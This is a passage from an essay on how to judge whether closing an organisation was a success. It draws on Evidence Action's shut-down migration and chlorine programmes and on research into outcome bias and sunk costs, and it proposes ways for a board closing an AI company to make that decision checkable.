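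In 2017 the charity expanded from about 16,000 households to about 158,000 and ran a new trial at that scale. Researchers randomly chose which branches of a local lender would offer the loans, and then which villages near those branches would receive them. They left one village in the middle of each group without loans, to see whether so many new migrants would take work from their neighbours.

Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018), in *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*, surveyed about 4,500 households. Where nobody nearby could get a loan, 31.6 per cent of households sent a migrant. In villages with loans, the figure was only 0.9 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 3.6. The plausible range for the effect runs from about −6 to 8 points, which rules out anything like the earlier gains. The researchers also found no clear effect on income, food spending or calories.

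Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme but repeated the trial in 2018. In February 2019, it heard allegations that the local lender had tried to bribe officials. Investigators couldn't confirm a bribe, but the lender didn't fully cooperate, and Evidence Action had already ended the partnership. It closed the programme a few months later. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives both the disappointing trial and the loss of the partner as reasons, but doesn't claim that the loans don't work. Rebuilding might have taken one or two years, and the charity thought the effort would do more good elsewhere.

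Several outsiders praised Evidence Action, the charity that ran No Lean Season. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, had named No Lean Season one of its top charities in 2017 and withdrew the recommendation after the trial. GiveWell said in its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* that Evidence Action's openness had increased its confidence in the organisation. In NPR's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money* (2019), a GiveWell employee said of the decision not to seek funds, "It makes us trust them more." A Vox article that Evidence Action links to on its website called the charity's transparency a model for other nonprofits. When the programme closed, GiveWell wrote in *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* that it agreed with the decision but would not call the programme "bad" or "ineffective".

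A donor's adviser and two news organisations praised the decision to end the programme, but none of them claimed that the programme had achieved its purpose. None of the praise came from the households that had been borrowing.

The results of the 2018 trial arrived after the closure and were better. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, found that loans raised migration by 12 percentage points in the districts where the small trials were held, and not at all in the new districts. They think loan officers, whose employer judged them by the number of loans they made, had concentrated on people who were going to migrate anyway.

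Evidence Action didn't have the 2018 results when it decided to close the programme, and 12 points was still far below what the small trials had led people to expect. It is therefore fairer to criticise the charity for not waiting for a trial it was already paying for than for closing a programme that partly worked. The charity would presumably answer that it no longer had anyone to run the programme.

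### What people say when organisations close

In *Tales from the Grave* (1996), Mark Hager and colleagues asked people connected with defunct nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul why their organisations had closed. Many mentioned a lack of money or people, but some said the work was complete. So a closure isn't always a failure, though people have a reason to give a flattering account of their own organisation's end.

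Robert Sutton studied eight organisations as they closed for *The Process of Organizational Death* (1987). Managers often expected staff to stop trying once they knew the end was coming, but many employees worked as hard as before. Sutton and Stanley Harris also described the farewell parties and dinners people held. Staff can evidently take pride in closing a place well even if they didn't want it to close. Both studies used a small number of hand-picked cases, so they can't show how common this is.

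Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson wrote a candid account of running a small charity that trained nurses in Ghana to advise new mothers on contraception. They had hoped their pilot would raise contraceptive use by 10 per cent, but it rose by about 3 per cent. When they reread the research, they noticed that similar programmes in Burkina Faso and Tanzania had not reduced pregnancies, probably because many new mothers there were breastfeeding or abstaining from sex.

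In *Why We Shut Down*, Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson describe closing the charity they founded, with the support of their donors and advisers. Nurses had kept telling them that the programme was helping, even at clinics where the founders could see that no counselling was taking place. The founders suspected that people would have been more enthusiastic if they had "buried the studies and blindly insisted on its success". They blame the way charities raise money, since a charity answers to its donors and can grow by telling a good story whether or not it helps anyone. They had only three employees when they closed, and they thought closing would be much harder for a large organisation.

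Evidence Action had to make a larger cut in 2026. It had installed tens of thousands of dispensers that let people in rural Africa add chlorine to their drinking water. An independent survey found that about 70 per cent fewer people in Uganda and Malawi had chlorinated water than the charity's own monitoring had indicated. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* sets out the charity's threshold, which is that a programme must cost no more than $690 for each year of healthy life it saves. The dispensers in Malawi cost $1,061 per year saved, so the charity is phasing them out over 24 months. Those in one part of Uganda cost $618 and will stay.

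Hundreds of thousands of people will lose access to dispensers they use for clean water. GiveWell, which declined to renew its funding, wrote that this was "still a program that helps people" but that the money would do more good elsewhere. That is a good reason for a funder comparing programmes to stop, but a family in Malawi that relied on a dispenser has still lost its clean water.

Tony, the chief executive of another charity that GiveWell has funded, added that being open about a failure is not the same as preventing one. He thought the funders had studied closely whether chlorine works but had looked much less closely at whether people were using it. People who praise an honest closure can easily forget that somebody should have noticed the problem years earlier.

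### Three experiments on judging decisions

Psychologists have found that people judge a decision partly by its outcome, even when the outcome shouldn't count. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a surgeon operated on a 55-year-old man with heart disease, knowing that 8 per cent of such patients die from the operation. The man lived in one version of the case and died in another. The students rated the decision more highly when he lived, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions.

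Twenty students is a small sample, but in 2023 Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 Americans and found a considerably larger effect. Outcomes affected the judgments even of people who said outcomes shouldn't matter. Outcomes also affect experts' judgments. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been injured. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent, with everything else the same, lowered the share who called the care appropriate by about 31 percentage points.

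Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied a different mistake in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked students to imagine running a company that has spent 90 per cent of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor then begins selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last million to finish the plane. When another 60 students were asked about spending a million on the same plane, with the same competitor but nothing spent so far, only 10 would do it. The first group may have thought a nearly finished plane was more likely to work, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

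Later studies have had mixed results. In 2014, a collaboration of 36 research teams asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. People were slightly keener to go if they had paid for the ticket. In a field experiment in Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues sold households a chlorine solution for their drinking water at different prices. They found no clear sign that paying more made people use it more.

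Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) examines how responsibility for a decision affects later spending on it. He had 240 business students act as a company's finance director. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made a choice that turned out badly gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million.

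This result has been harder to repeat. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of it among 365 people in 1993, but a 2012 review that pooled many experiments found that people persist more when they were responsible for the original decision. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. New managers may be more honest about a predecessor's mistakes, or they may welcome the chance to blame someone else.

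Founders who have spent a decade building an AI company are poor judges of whether closing it would be a success. At Anthropic, closing the company would require their votes. They should ignore money already spent but consider money the company has promised to pay, because closing might release it from some of those contracts.

### If the ending works, nothing happens

A board that stops a drug trial early can count the injuries in each group. If directors close an AI company to prevent a catastrophe and they succeed, people can see the lost jobs, angry customers and worthless shares, but not the harm the directors prevented.

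Suppose the directors believe that the chance of a catastrophe in the next three years is 15 per cent if they carry on and 13 per cent if they close. These numbers are invented, and the last column is a guess.

| Decision | What happens next | Chance | What people would probably say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | No catastrophe | 87% | They destroyed a great company over nothing |
| Close | Another developer causes a catastrophe | 13% | They were right to worry, but closing didn't help |
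| Carry on | No catastrophe | 85% | The fears were exaggerated |
| Carry on | Catastrophe | 15% | They should have stopped |

Cutting the risk by 2 points would be worth a great deal if the catastrophe could kill millions of people. But the directors would most likely look foolish if they closed the project and sensible if they continued it.

Waiting would not settle the argument either, because people would learn almost nothing from whether a catastrophe happened. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the closure cut the three-year risk to 13 per cent and that it left the risk at 15 per cent. If three years pass without a catastrophe, her confidence that the closure helped should rise to 87/(87 + 85), or 50.6 per cent. If a catastrophe happens, her confidence should fall to 13/(13 + 15), or about 46 per cent.

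There is some evidence that people undervalue prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not on preparation, although the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

People can sometimes judge a precaution by comparing those who took it with those who did not. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been a myth. Their best evidence was that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Defenders of the work replied that those countries relied less on computers and used software that others had already fixed.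 People judging an AI company's closure would not have even that comparison and would have to rely largely on the evidence the directors had.

### Who would accept the end of an AI company

Freedom to Marry's employees were happy because they had won, and other groups wanted to hire them. AI researchers could also find work easily, but often at a rival, which might defeat the purpose of ending the project. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 over Sam Altman's dismissal. They might respond better to an ending based on strong evidence of danger, but this is a guess. Sutton's cases suggest that many would at least work properly until the end.

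Most investors would probably call a closure a failure, even if they agreed that the company was dangerous, because they would lose their money and investors in its competitors might gain. Charities' donors are a poor guide to how investors would react, because donors never expected their money back. GiveWell, for example, could ask for its share of No Lean Season's unspent funds to go to a deworming programme. Before OpenAI restructured, its operating agreement said it would be wise for investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", but they did not behave like donors in November 2023. A pension fund with shares in every large company might judge a closure differently, because a catastrophe would hurt all of its holdings, but nobody has tested this.

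**Customers and beneficiaries.** An AI developer's customers would lose something they use every day, as people in Malawi will. Giving them 24 months, as Evidence Action is doing, would soften the loss. But customers are only a small part of the people such a company says it serves. If its mission is to benefit humanity, its beneficiaries include people who have never used a chatbot and people who aren't born yet. They can't be asked whether the closure was a success, and anyone it saved would never know. Somebody would have to speak for them, and would probably be guessing.

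**The public.** Forum readers of Dickens's essay predicted that people would see a closure as an excuse for losing the race. They may be right, but the praise Evidence Action received is stronger support for the view that openness can earn trust, though it came mostly from specialists who could read the trial for themselves. A closure in favour of a safer rival might be easiest to defend at OpenAI, whose charter counts helping someone else succeed as fulfilling the mission.

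It would help if the directors were honest about which kind of success they were claiming. A company that closed because it couldn't make its models safe could truthfully say that it had served its purpose by stopping. That is a smaller and more believable claim than "We have achieved our purpose," which would be untrue.

### How to make the judgement checkable

Although a board can't prove that it prevented a catastrophe, it can let others check whether it decided well. Before it votes, it should write down what would count as a successful ending, which depends on why it wants to end the project.

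| Reason for closing | What to write down before the vote | What a reviewer could check later |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose is achieved | The result that counts, and who will maintain it | Whether the result has lasted |
| The purpose is out of reach | What the company tried, and what would have shown a way forward | Whether others already knew of a way that the board missed |
| The project does harm | The evidence of danger, and the risk with and without the project | Whether independent researchers can reproduce the evidence, and where the work went |
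| Someone else would do better | How the two compare, and what the other has promised | Whether the other kept its promises |

Evidence Action's $690 threshold shows how useful such a criterion can be. Even readers who think the figure too strict can see that the Malawi programme missed it by a wide margin. But a threshold is useful only if the data behind it are reliable, and the charity's earlier figures came from its own field staff, who wanted the programme to succeed. An AI board would have the same problem if it set a limit on dangerous behaviour but let the company's managers measure that behaviour.

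The board should publish its reasons within days of the decision. Some of the evidence might help people misuse AI, so the board could publish a summary and give the full file to reviewers who can keep it secret. The published account should include the arguments for carrying on and name any directors who voted against closing. The Bank of England, for example, publishes how each member of its committee voted on interest rates. A record of dissent protects the minority if they turn out to be right, and makes it harder for the majority to claim later that the answer was obvious.

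The board could also make forecasts that can be tested without a catastrophe. It might say, for example, that there is a 70 per cent chance that fewer than half of its researchers will join rivals within a year. Forecasters often score such predictions by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The board would score 0.09 if fewer than half joined rivals and 0.49 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. A reviewer could learn little about the board's judgement from one forecast, but could tell from twenty or thirty whether it had been seriously overoptimistic.

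Outcome bias makes the timing of a review important. One panel could read the file within a few months of the closure and record whether the decision was reasonable, before anyone knew much about its consequences. After perhaps five years, different people could check the forecasts and find out where the models, staff and customers had gone. In judging whether the board decided well, they should ignore anything it learned later or could not have known. By that standard, nobody should hold the 2018 trial results against Evidence Action.

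GiveWell already does something like the later review. Its *Lookback* compares the results of a grant of about $65 million for the chlorine dispensers with what it had expected when it recommended the grant in January 2022. The reviewers thought the work had gone well, with about 53,000 dispensers in place at the end of 2023 against a forecast of 51,000, though they lowered their estimate of the benefits somewhat. The independent survey of Uganda and Malawi then found that few people were using the dispensers. Reviewers who rely on what is easy to count can miss what matters, so an AI company's reviewers would need their own access to the models and the staff.

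The people who judge the ending would need another source of funding, because the company would no longer exist to pay them. The board could set money aside in advance with a university or national academy that has no stake in the result.

Finally, the board should keep the same file whenever it seriously considers closing but votes to carry on. Otherwise, reviewers would examine only the directors who closed their companies, and those who carried on and were lucky would never have to explain their decision.
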